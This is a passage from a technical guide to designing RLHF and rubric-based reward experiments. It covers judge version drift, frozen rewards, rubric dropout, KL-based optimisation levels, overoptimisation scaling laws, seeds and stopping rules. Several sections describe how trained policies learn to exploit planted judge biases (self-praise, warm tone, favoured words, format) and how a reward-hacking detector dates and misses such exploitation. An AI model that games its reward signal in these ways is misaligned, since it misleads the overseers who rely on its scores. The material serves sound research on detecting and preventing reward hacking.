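| Answers every part of the question | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the detail needed to act on the answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps a plain, polite tone | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Response A scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7 and Response B scores (2 + 1 + 2)/10 = 0.5. If somebody replaces the weighted score with the fraction of criteria met, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.75. The judge's verdicts are the same, but training would favour the response with the factual error.

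### When a hosted judge changes or disappears

The team can hash a model it has downloaded, but not one that another company runs. The team sees only the hosted model's name, and some names are aliases that the company can point at a newer version.

A new version of a judge model can change its verdicts a great deal. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) ran a registered comparison of earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of conference papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points for one model and 53 for the other. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on no more than five papers.

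Newer versions are not always harsher. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They describe a judge's score for proposal x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

where z(x) is the judge's assessment of the proposal on each criterion, w the importance it gives to each, b its general leniency, and g the step that turns the total into a score. An update can change any of these, and each change needs a different remedy.

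The move from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mostly changed b. The new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. A team can partly correct such a shift by fitting a formula that converts old scores to new ones (calibration).

Gemma 4 ranked the proposals differently from Gemma 3. It was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. No formula can convert the old scores to new ones, because proposals with equal old scores can have different new ones. The team has to rescore everything or keep the old judge.

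Mistral-Small 3.2 wrote a specific rationale for each proposal but gave 93 per cent of them the same score, which makes it useless as a judge for this task. Zhang and Yang also report that 59 per cent of the top-ranked proposals changed with this update. However, Mistral's scores were already unstable from one run to the next, and the update added only 14 percentage points to the normal turnover, compared with 35 for Gemma.

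Zhang and Yang propose auditing a new version of the judge before relying on it, using about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples. The audit checks first whether the scores have bunched together, then whether their order has changed by more than repeat runs would explain, and finally whether their overall level has moved. They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but applied them unchanged to two pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 met the audit's criteria for calibration, which reduced the share of pass-or-fail disagreements from 33 to 19 per cent on a larger set of proposals. The remaining disagreement may be acceptable for a dashboard, but it is too high for an experiment meant to detect a gain of a few points.

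A team also needs to notice when a change happens. Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. One hosted judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through and failed all 12 checks. Sunkavalli kept the judge's completed Portuguese scores, left its English scores blank and added no substitute, as the plan required. Detecting a shift in scores takes more examples than detecting a missing model. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, but the smallest change needed about 100.

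Fixed examples with human labels can also distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the policy. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) periodically has the current judge rescore such a set. The policy can't affect those scores, because the responses never change. The method identified a real version change in all 60 test runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs where nothing had changed. However, a set collected before training won't reveal a change in the judge that affects only the unusual responses a heavily trained policy writes.

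What the team should do about a change depends on the stage:

- **During training**, it should stop the run. Checkpoints from before the last successful check remain valid, and the team can still choose among them. If it wants to train further, it should freeze a new judge and start again from the base policy, since a policy that continues from the old checkpoint will have learned from two different rewards.
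- **During diagnosis or acceptance**, it should rescore the stored responses of both policies with one replacement judge. It must never compare the base policy's scores from the old judge with the trained policy's scores from the new one.

The team should name the replacement judge in advance. Otherwise, it could try several and keep the one that scores its policy highest. Under a similar rule in *ROSE* (2026), an evaluation method for database queries, a new judge replaces the old one only if it agrees better with expert judgements on all four chosen measures. Every score also carries the judge's name and date. The simplest protection is to use an open-weight judge and keep a copy.

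### Which changes are harmless

Suppose the old judge gives the checkpoint at step 200 a score of 0.60, and a new judge gives the checkpoint at step 300 a score of 0.66. If the new judge is more lenient by 0.08, the policy has got worse by 0.02 while its recorded score has risen. Only rescoring both checkpoints with the same judge would reveal the decline.

Some changes to the reward don't affect training at all. Many teams that train on rubrics use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. Each response's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is

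Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Adding a constant to every reward in the group changes Rᵢ and μ equally, and multiplying every reward by a positive constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally. Either way, the advantage stays the same. *Rubric Dropout* proves a version of this for the total weight in the rubric formula, which therefore has no effect on a GRPO update as long as the whole group shares it.

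The result doesn't carry over to every method. PPO with a fixed KL penalty typically maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. Best-of-n sampling selects the same response after any conversion that preserves the order of the scores. Dividing each reward by the length of its response can change which response scores highest, so it isn't harmless under any of these methods. Even after a harmless change, the team has to convert the earlier scores before plotting them on the same chart as the new ones.

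Bug fixes need more suspicion, because a test on stored responses can miss errors that training will make more common. Suppose the parser misreads one response in a thousand, and the team tests a corrected version on 500 stored responses. There is a 61 per cent chance that the 500 include no misread response, in which case the two versions will agree on all of them. But if the misreading gives high scores, training will produce more of the responses that trigger it. A fix is safe to apply during a run only if the team can show from the code or the mathematics that it can't change any score that matters to training.

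### Separate rubrics for training and acceptance

The training team should write the training rubric, because it knows which criteria a judge can check consistently and with little compute many thousands of times. It can use a language model to draft the criteria. People outside the team should write the acceptance rubric, preferably subject experts and staff who deal with users' complaints. They should finish before training begins, without seeing the training rubric, and give their rubric to the custodian who holds the acceptance prompts.

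The two rubrics will overlap, since both will ask for accuracy. Separate authors are meant to keep the same omissions from appearing in both. *Rubric Dropout* follows this pattern in its medical experiments, where an automated process produced the training rubrics and physicians wrote the rubrics for the test, HealthBench-Hard.

One training rubric shows the danger of using the same criteria for training and acceptance testing. It concerns the age at which children suffer a common elbow injury. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires two names for the injury to appear at least twice each. A policy can learn to meet both criteria without giving parents better information, and an acceptance test based on the same rubric would count this as an improvement.

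### How policies exploit a frozen judge

Freezing makes scores comparable, but it also gives the policy a stable target. If a judge overrates some habit, it will do so at every step, and training will keep reinforcing that habit. Larger reward models and more training data can reduce the problem, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* notes, but they don't remove it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how policies discover such flaws by planting them. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge grades a response against the rubric and a second checks for an irrelevant feature. The training reward is

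J = J₀ + αb

where J₀ is the rubric score, b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α is the size of the bonus, normally 0.5. Because the researchers record J₀ separately, they can see whether the policy is improving or just collecting the bonus.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two datasets with four planted biases: favoured words, a particular format, a warm tone and self-praise. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common step.

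| Planted bias | Start on HealthBench (medical questions) | Start on VerInstruct (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Step 68 | Not observed |
| Favoured words | Step 91 | Step 116 |
| Particular format | Not observed | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Step 460 | Step 478 |

A team that stopped at step 200 would have seen only three of the six failures, so a short trial run is weak evidence of how reliable a judge will be in a long one.

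Wang and colleagues found that exploitation started sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. They measured this tendency with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, where a value above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful responses. On VerInstruct, the ratio was 1.09 for favoured words, 0.86 for format and 0.53 for self-praise, and exploitation began in that order. A likely reason is that training reinforces a harmless habit along with the good answers it appears in, until the habit is common enough to earn rewards by itself. The pattern rests on six runs of one small model, but if it holds more widely, policies will first find the flaws that reward features already associated with good answers.

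On an outside test of instruction following, the policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without a planted bias and 31.7 for the base policy. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that a language model judges, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also favoured some of the habits the policy had acquired, and an acceptance judge could do the same.

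An ordinary training run has no separate record of the clean score. Wang and colleagues therefore built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards logged at each training step. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, measures how common that feature is, and narrows down when its frequency began to rise sharply.

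Over the six runs, the best version's errors in dating the start totalled 120 steps, compared with 198 for a general coding agent built on the same language model. Two simpler monitors, which read a few responses at each of 16 fixed steps, each missed three of the six cases. The detector cost about five US cents per run.

All six runs contained exploitation, so these results don't measure how often the detector would flag a policy that had none. The detector was also better at estimating when exploitation began than at identifying its form. In the HealthBench run with favoured words, its estimate was only five steps early, but it described the main problem as growing length, even though it cited the planted phrase as evidence. The illustrative team could use such a detector to decide which responses to read, and measure exploitation in the diagnostic stage.

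### Refreshing the reward during training

An alternative to a fixed reward is to keep retraining the reward model on responses from the latest policy. Bai and colleagues did this in their online training, updating the reward model and the policy about once a week with new human comparisons. After graders have compared responses that show some of the policy's new behaviours with better answers, the next reward model can learn to penalise those behaviours.

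A better reward model doesn't necessarily fix a policy that has already been over-optimised. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, restarting each round from the base policy was robust but limited how far the policy could develop. Policies that started rounds in other ways often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

A team that trains on rubrics can revise the criteria instead. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a model to write research reports, argues that fixed rubrics can't adapt as the policy discovers new evidence and behaviour. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the DR Tulu system adds negative criteria when it detects new forms of reward hacking. OnlineRubrics, a comparison method in *EvoRubrics* (2026), uses an outside language model to propose new criteria during training and adds them to a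 growing pool.

*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that such methods react only to behaviour the policy has already produced. It tries to repair the rubric before training, by simulating how a policy might exploit it and adding criteria that catch the resulting defects. The team can still freeze the finished rubric. But the repair can cover only the exploits that the simulation finds, and CHERRL's policies took hundreds of steps to find some of theirs.

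It is also hard to tell whether revising a rubric helped, because the policy would have kept changing anyway. *RARE* (2026) solves this by training two copies of the same checkpoint for 20 more steps, one with the old rubric and one with the revised rubric, on the same data in the same order. Any difference between them then comes from the rubric or from chance. The 20 extra steps seem worthwhile when a revision takes a lot of work.

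### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026, leaves the rubric's wording unchanged but ignores a random selection of its criteria at each training step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time, while a response that is better in many ways usually still scores higher. All the responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

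The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they graded the policy on prompts from outside the training data, taking the proxy score from this judge and the gold score from a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the gold score on the medical test peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. On a science test, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

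Dropout made the later decline smaller. The table gives the average gold score on the medical test over steps 400 to 600, except for the run at 60 per cent, which is averaged over steps 400 to 540.

| Criteria left out | Average gold score | Reported gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | – |
| 20% | 28.7 | +0.6 |
| 30% | 29.2 | +1.0 |
| 40% | 28.5 | +0.4 |
| 50% | 30.1 | +2.0 |
| 60% | 27.7 | −0.5 |

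The same model gained more on the science test, with 6.4 points at a rate of 30 per cent and 7.0 points at 50 per cent.

The researchers compared the dropout rates on HealthBench-Hard, which they also used to report the medical gains, and they describe no separate selection set. The 2.0-point gain is therefore the best of five results and probably overstates what the 50 per cent rate would achieve on new prompts. The differences between rates are also small compared with the variation between runs. Among the medical settings with ordinary dropout, only the 4-billion-parameter model at 50 per cent had a second run. The two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, against 23.2 without dropout. The paper's largest medical gain, 3.0 points, comes from the first run, and the second showed no gain. The science results are more convincing because both rates produced gains about twice the gap between those two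 medical runs, although each rate was run only once.

Dropout also did little to improve the best checkpoint. On the medical test, the 8-billion-parameter runs with dropout peaked at gold scores between 30.6 and 31.5 per cent, compared with 31.2 without it. On the science test, dropout raised the peak by about two points. It mainly limited the damage from training too long, which matters less to a team that can identify a good early checkpoint.

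The method suits long rubrics better than short ones. The medical training rubrics had about 30 criteria on average, and the method always keeps at least three. The illustrative team's rubric has only four, so the method could leave out just one at a time, and a quarter of the time that would be the criterion on factual errors. The paper suggests exempting essential criteria but includes no test of this.

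Long rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If three criteria are near-copies and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of being left out, all three disappear only 12.5 per cent of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together, which raises that chance to 50 per cent. It improved the gold score in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain depends on the choice of medical runs. In the earlier pair, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

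### Freezing the updating rule

A valid experiment can use a changing reward if the team decides how it will change before seeing any results. Rubric Dropout does this by calculating each random selection from the prompt's identifier and the step number, so anyone with the code can reproduce every reward.

Refreshing a reward model takes more planning. The illustrative team might register this rule. After every 200 steps, the training graders compare 400 new pairs of responses from the current policy. The team retrains the reward model on all the comparisons so far, using the same starting weights and settings, and restarts the policy from the base. It refreshes the reward model at most three times and records the hash of each version.

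If a language model revises the rubric, the team has to freeze that model and its instructions. Under the instructions in *AMARIS* (2026), for example, the model has to set harder criteria when scores level off near the top, avoid drastic changes while training is going well, and keep the maximum total reward at or below 5. Freezing the model and instructions fixes the procedure for producing future criteria, although their wording remains unknown. A plan that says only "We will fix the rubric if it looks wrong" lets the team keep revising until it likes the results. If a problem arises that the procedure doesn't cover, the team should stop the run and record any change as an amendment to its plan.

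Each refresh also needs held-out data that no earlier version has used. Once the team has seen which validation pairs the first reward model got wrong, it can correct those errors without improving the model elsewhere. The team could divide its 500 validation prompts into four groups of 125, one for the original reward model and one for each refresh, and collect responses from the current policy for each new group. Smaller groups make the accuracy estimates less precise. For a reward model with 75 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points with 500 pairs, one per prompt, but 3.9 points with 125. With more than three refreshes, the team could hardly tell whether a new version was better than the last.

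To compare checkpoints from different rounds, the team should score each checkpoint's stored responses with every version of the reward model. The gold reference, the acceptance rubric and the acceptance judge must stay frozen throughout, and nobody may use their scores to decide when or how to refresh the reward model. Otherwise the policy would be training indirectly against the gold reference, and the team would have no independent way to test it.

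For a first experiment, the team in this example should probably keep its reward fixed. It has few validation prompts to spare, and a fixed reward makes any decline in quality easier to trace. Refreshing the reward becomes worthwhile if the gold score peaks before the policy is good enough to use.

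## How much optimisation to apply, and fixing it in advance

Once the reward is frozen, the illustrative team has to decide how hard to train against it. Too little training misses possible improvements, and too much lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors. Optimisation moves the policy away from the base policy, and KL divergence measures that distance in nats. The first nat usually improves the answers a lot and later ones improve them less, until a further nat makes them worse. The team fixes the amount of optimisation, called the optimisation level, before training and states it in nats, in n for best-of-n sampling or in training steps.

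### Measuring the spend

For best-of-n sampling, the spend follows from n. Rank every response the base policy could write to a prompt by its proxy reward, and let u be a response's place in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw from the base policy is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the winning responses. Their average ln u is −1/n, which gives

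KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL in nats | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 4.55 |

Each row of four times as much sampling adds only 1.2 to 1.4 nats.

The derivation assumes that no two responses are the same. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound and can be far too high. If a model has two equally likely answers, selection can at most return the better one every time, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 4.55 nats at n = 256. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest response. If no response is likelier than one in a million, the error at n = 256 is at most 0.13 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for long chat answers but not for multiple-choice questions. For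 short answers, the paper gives an estimator that uses the base policy's probability of each selected response.

Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so the team has to sample responses from the trained policy and average ln π − ln π₀. The plan needs to state whether the KL is per token or per response, because two plans that both say only "KL of 4" could differ by a factor of several hundred. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO, logged a KL of 0.0009 at step 15 and 0.007 at step 45. Over the same 30 steps, correct answers on 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28, a drop of 17 percentage points. A divergence of 0.007 nats between whole responses can't change the probability of any outcome by more than 6 percentage points, so the logged figure is probably an average per token. Over a 300-token answer, that comes to about 2 nats.

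### The rise and fall of the gold score

The best-known measurements come from the simulation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers held back 10 per cent of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and PPO without a KL penalty. They scaled the gold scores so that the base policy's average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

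With d = √KL, the average gold gain R followed two simple curves:

R = d(α − βd)  for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d)  for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α reflects how quickly quality rises at the start, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Larger proxies had smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher.

The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve had no comparable test, because they chose its form after seeing the full runs.

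Both curves are averages over many prompts, and the general pattern can't be seen in the results for a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a much higher proxy score, but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, the highest of all.

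To find each peak, set the slope of the curve to zero:

- **Best-of-n:** α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.
- **Reinforcement learning:** α − β ln d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is βd.

If the illustrative team's reinforcement learning has α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold gain peaks at 1.36, where d = e (about 2.72) and the KL is 7.4 nats.

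| KL in nats | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold gain | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.23 |

The first nat buys nearly three-quarters of the available gain, and the four nats between 4 and 8 buy only 0.05.

Past the peak, reinforcement learning can lose its gain quickly. By its formula, the gain returns to zero at e times the peak distance. In the PPO runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. If such a run peaked at step 300, its gain would be gone by about step 800. Best-of-n loses its gain at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL, but KL grows so slowly with n that few teams would reach that point. If the peak is at n = 64, the gain disappears near n = 900,000.

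Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same hump with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven strengths of KL constraint, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Performance rose and then fell as the constraint loosened, and runs with loose constraints peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning curve and the best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, both fitted these results well. The team designing the experiment can therefore use the formulas to decide where to measure, but shouldn't rely on them to predict scores it hasn't measured.

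### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels. More labels gave better results, but the coefficients didn't follow a simple pattern. Their reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The illustrative team's 5,000 labelled pairs are well above that threshold, but the 2,500 in each half of a split-half check are only slightly above it.

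*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL budget.

Suppose the gold rewards of the possible responses are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the base policy chooses among them without regard to reward. A standard inequality limits how far any average can move when a distribution changes. For any function f,

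average of f under the trained policy ≤ K + ln(average of exp f under the base policy)

Let f = t(R − μ), where R is now the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the last term is t²σ²/2. Writing Δ for the trained policy's average gain and dividing by t gives

Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, so the tightest limit comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. The two terms are then equal, and

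Δ ≤ σ√(2K)

The limit from the labels is calculated the same way. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the labels carry information about roughly 2pM candidates, and no policy can do better than picking the best of them. The gain from doing so is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), and the lower of the two limits applies.

The first limit holds for any policy, even one trained directly on the gold reward, so a predicted gain above it must be wrong. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning curve predicts a gain of 0.50 at 0.1 nats, above the limit of 0.45. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curve probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite. They also suggest that retraining the reward model over k rounds adds βd ln k to the gain, up to some maximum k. In the illustrative case at 7.4 nats, seven rounds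 would give a gain of 4.0, above the limit of 3.8.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reference and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain at any n.

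For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0 for log M, 80.3 for √M and 57.1 for M. Across all three proxy sizes, √log M explained 97.0 to 99.2 per cent with clean labels, and 94.7 to 96.3 per cent when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They don't distinguish √log M from log M for the smallest proxy, where log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels.

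The experiment also breaks a rule of this protocol, since the researchers chose the best n on the same 128 prompts they used to report the gain. That probably inflates the height of the peaks more than it distorts their growth with M. A larger gap is that the fits cover the height of the peak but not the KL at which it occurs, so the paper's advice to set K in proportion to log(pM) rests mainly on the theory. The researchers also did not train a policy with reinforcement learning or use human preferences.

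The advice also doesn't give the example team a number, because nobody knows p. With 5,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at 9.2 nats if every labelled response is relevant to every prompt, 4.6 nats if 1 per cent are, and 2.4 nats if 0.1 per cent are. The theory is more informative about the effect of adding labels. Doubling them supports at most another 0.7 nats, and the team would need about 55 times as many to justify moving from 4 nats to 8 on these grounds.

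### Does the gold score have to fall?

Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the gain that levels off when the labels run out, while the curves fitted by Gao and colleagues turn downwards. The limit can't show that the gain falls. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues use to show that the limit is nearly achievable would never cause a fall, because it scores each response at its expected gold reward given the labels. A higher proxy score therefore means a higher gold score on average, and a response that the labels don't cover gets no bonus.

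Ordinary noise in the reward model doesn't produce a decline either. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score still raises the gold score, but by less. When the noise varies as much as the gold scores do, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy moving towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on moderately long answers might learn that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

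Other work suggests that the decline is common but not universal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect proxy too far must reduce the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as n increased. A team can't tell from the number of labels whether its reward model will behave this way, so it has to measure gold scores beyond the expected peak.

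### Choosing the levels before seeing the curve

Suppose the illustrative team measures only at 1, 2, 4 and 8 nats. The gold gain rises at every level, so the team may conclude that more training would help, although the policy has already passed its peak by 8 nats. At 16 nats the gain is 0.13 lower than at 8, a drop that measurement error could easily hide. At 32 nats the gain is 0.76, which is 0.60 lower than at 8 and hard to miss. If KL grows with the square of the steps, going from 16 to 32 nats takes 41 per cent more training, which seems worthwhile to locate the decline.

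The team can estimate where the peak lies by running best-of-n first, on prompts from the policy-optimisation set. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both reduced the noise by averaging over all possible sets of n responses from a large pool, but this requires a gold score for every response. A team that pays human graders can instead draw 1,024 responses in order and have the graders judge only those that beat every earlier response on the proxy. On average, about 7.5 responses per prompt meet this condition, so a pilot with 100 prompts needs about 750 judgements.

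A pilot on a smaller policy is less dependable. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. But in Rafailov and colleagues' DPO experiments, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones under the same settings, and deteriorated almost immediately.

A team that chooses its optimisation levels after seeing the curve can make a method look better than it is, even without noise. Suppose a new method and an old one both follow the illustrative curve exactly. After seeing the new method's results, the team reports it at 8 nats and compares it with the old method at 16 nats, where somebody happened to have stopped. The new method then appears better by 0.13. If the scores are noisy, each extra level also adds another chance of a lucky result, and the same problem arises when the team chooses one checkpoint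 from the grid.

The illustrative team chooses KL levels of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 nats per response. A policy's KL won't match these values exactly, so for each level the team uses the first checkpoint whose measured KL reaches it.

### Comparing different methods

KL is a good measure of how much optimisation has been applied within one method, but a poor one for comparing methods, because it counts every change in the policy's outputs, whether or not the change affects quality. If a policy learns to begin every answer with a phrase that the base policy used once in a thousand answers, its KL from the base policy is 6.9 nats, though its answers are no better. If it instead stops making an error that spoiled one answer in ten and changes nothing else, the KL is only 0.1 nats.

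Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and more before its score declined. A comparison at 4 nats would therefore favour best-of-n early in training and might favour PPO later. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares best-of-n with a policy limited to Δ nats by setting n to exp(Δ), which is 55 for 4 nats. But the KL-limited policy in that comparison is the theoretical optimum for its budget, and PPO may not come close to it.

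If both methods use the same frozen reward model, the team should match them on proxy reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO at first needed a larger proxy gain to reach the same gold score and later reached a higher peak. If the methods use different reward models, their proxy scores aren't comparable either. The team should then give each method the same number of registered levels and seeds, select each method's best level by the same rule, and compare the gold scores on fresh prompts. It should also report how much compute each method uses, since one that needs 256 responses per question may require too much to deploy.

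The KL penalty is a training setting and doesn't measure how much optimisation a run has applied. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, a stronger penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, and it didn't improve the gold score at a given KL. They warn that this result may depend on other training settings. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and increased the win rate. The two findings are compatible if the run with the weaker penalty had passed its peak win rate. To show that a penalty does more than slow the policy down, a team has to compare gold scores at equal KL.

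### How many seeds to run

A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the prompts. Runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned one model with three seeds, and the results spanned 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change it tried to the data or training recipe. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve language models, found standard deviations across three seeds that were mostly between 1 and 3 points but reached 6.9 on coding.

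If s is the standard deviation between seeds and δ the gain the team wants to detect, the usual formula for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level is

seeds per method ≈ 15.7 × (s/δ)²

| Standard deviation between seeds | Seeds to detect 2 points | Seeds to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16 | 3 |
| 3 points | 36 | 6 |
| 5 points | 99 | 16 |

The formula is slightly optimistic for the smallest numbers. The value of s has to come from separate runs, because the spread across prompts or across checkpoints of one run measures something else and can be much smaller.

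Few teams can do 100 runs, and three runs give only a rough estimate of s. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the standard deviation then extends from about half to six times the measured value. Three seeds are still much better than one, because the illustrative team can see whether the decline at 32 nats happens in every run, but they are too few to determine whether 4 nats is better than 8.

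The number of seeds a team needs depends on its claim. To test whether one particular checkpoint is better than the base policy, the team needs enough acceptance prompts but no additional seeds. A claim that the training method works requires enough seeds, however many prompts the team uses. In both cases the team reports every seed it ran, including failures.

### Writing a stopping rule in advance

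The simplest rule is to train to the highest registered level and stop. This uses the most computing time, but nobody has to make a decision while looking at the scores. A team that wants to use less can add a rule for stopping early.

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping a run after k consecutive declines in its held-out score and keeping the best checkpoint. They tested the rule on simulated training jobs, where they knew which runs were over-optimising. With k = 2, it caught 99 per cent of those runs and wrongly stopped 1.5 per cent of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at its halfway point wrongly ended 64.5 per cent of the healthy ones. With k = 4 or more, the rule rarely took effect.

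The low false-alarm rate depends on healthy runs improving to the end, as they did in the simulation. A real run may level off instead. If the illustrative policy's quality were the same at all six levels and the measurement errors were independent, the sequence would contain two declines in a row 52 per cent of the time and three in a row 11 per cent of the time. The team should therefore require a minimum fall as well as a set number of consecutive declines.

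Training can instead stop when a reward-hacking detector raises an alarm. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), this gave a higher win rate than training with a KL penalty, with GPT-4 as the judge. The team would have to freeze the detector and its alarm threshold before the run, as it does with the reward.

The illustrative team registers the following rule:

- Each of three seeds trains until its measured KL reaches 32 nats per response, or until step 1,500 if that comes first.
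- A run stops early only if its gold score on the selection prompts has declined at three consecutive levels and is at least 5 points below its peak. The team records the remaining levels as not run.
- If a run crashes, the team restarts it from the last saved state with the same seed. A low score is not a reason to restart.
- Nobody adds a level between the registered ones. If the gold score is highest at 32 nats, the team reports that it did not find the peak, and treats any longer run as a new experiment with its own plan.

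## Registering checkpoints and choosing one without bias

The illustrative team's plan produces 18 checkpoints, one for each of six KL levels in each of three runs. Only one can go to the acceptance test. If the team picks the checkpoint that scores highest on its selection prompts, that score will usually be too high because of selection bias. To control this bias, the team first needs a fixed list of candidates.

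### What the team registers

A checkpoint is a candidate only if the plan specified it before training. The plan can identify a checkpoint by its step number or, as in this example, as the first one whose measured KL reaches a set level. The second method requires a fixed way of measuring KL, because a noisy estimate could reach 4 nats before the true KL does. The team therefore saves the weights every 10 steps and estimates each checkpoint's KL on the same 500 policy-optimisation prompts.

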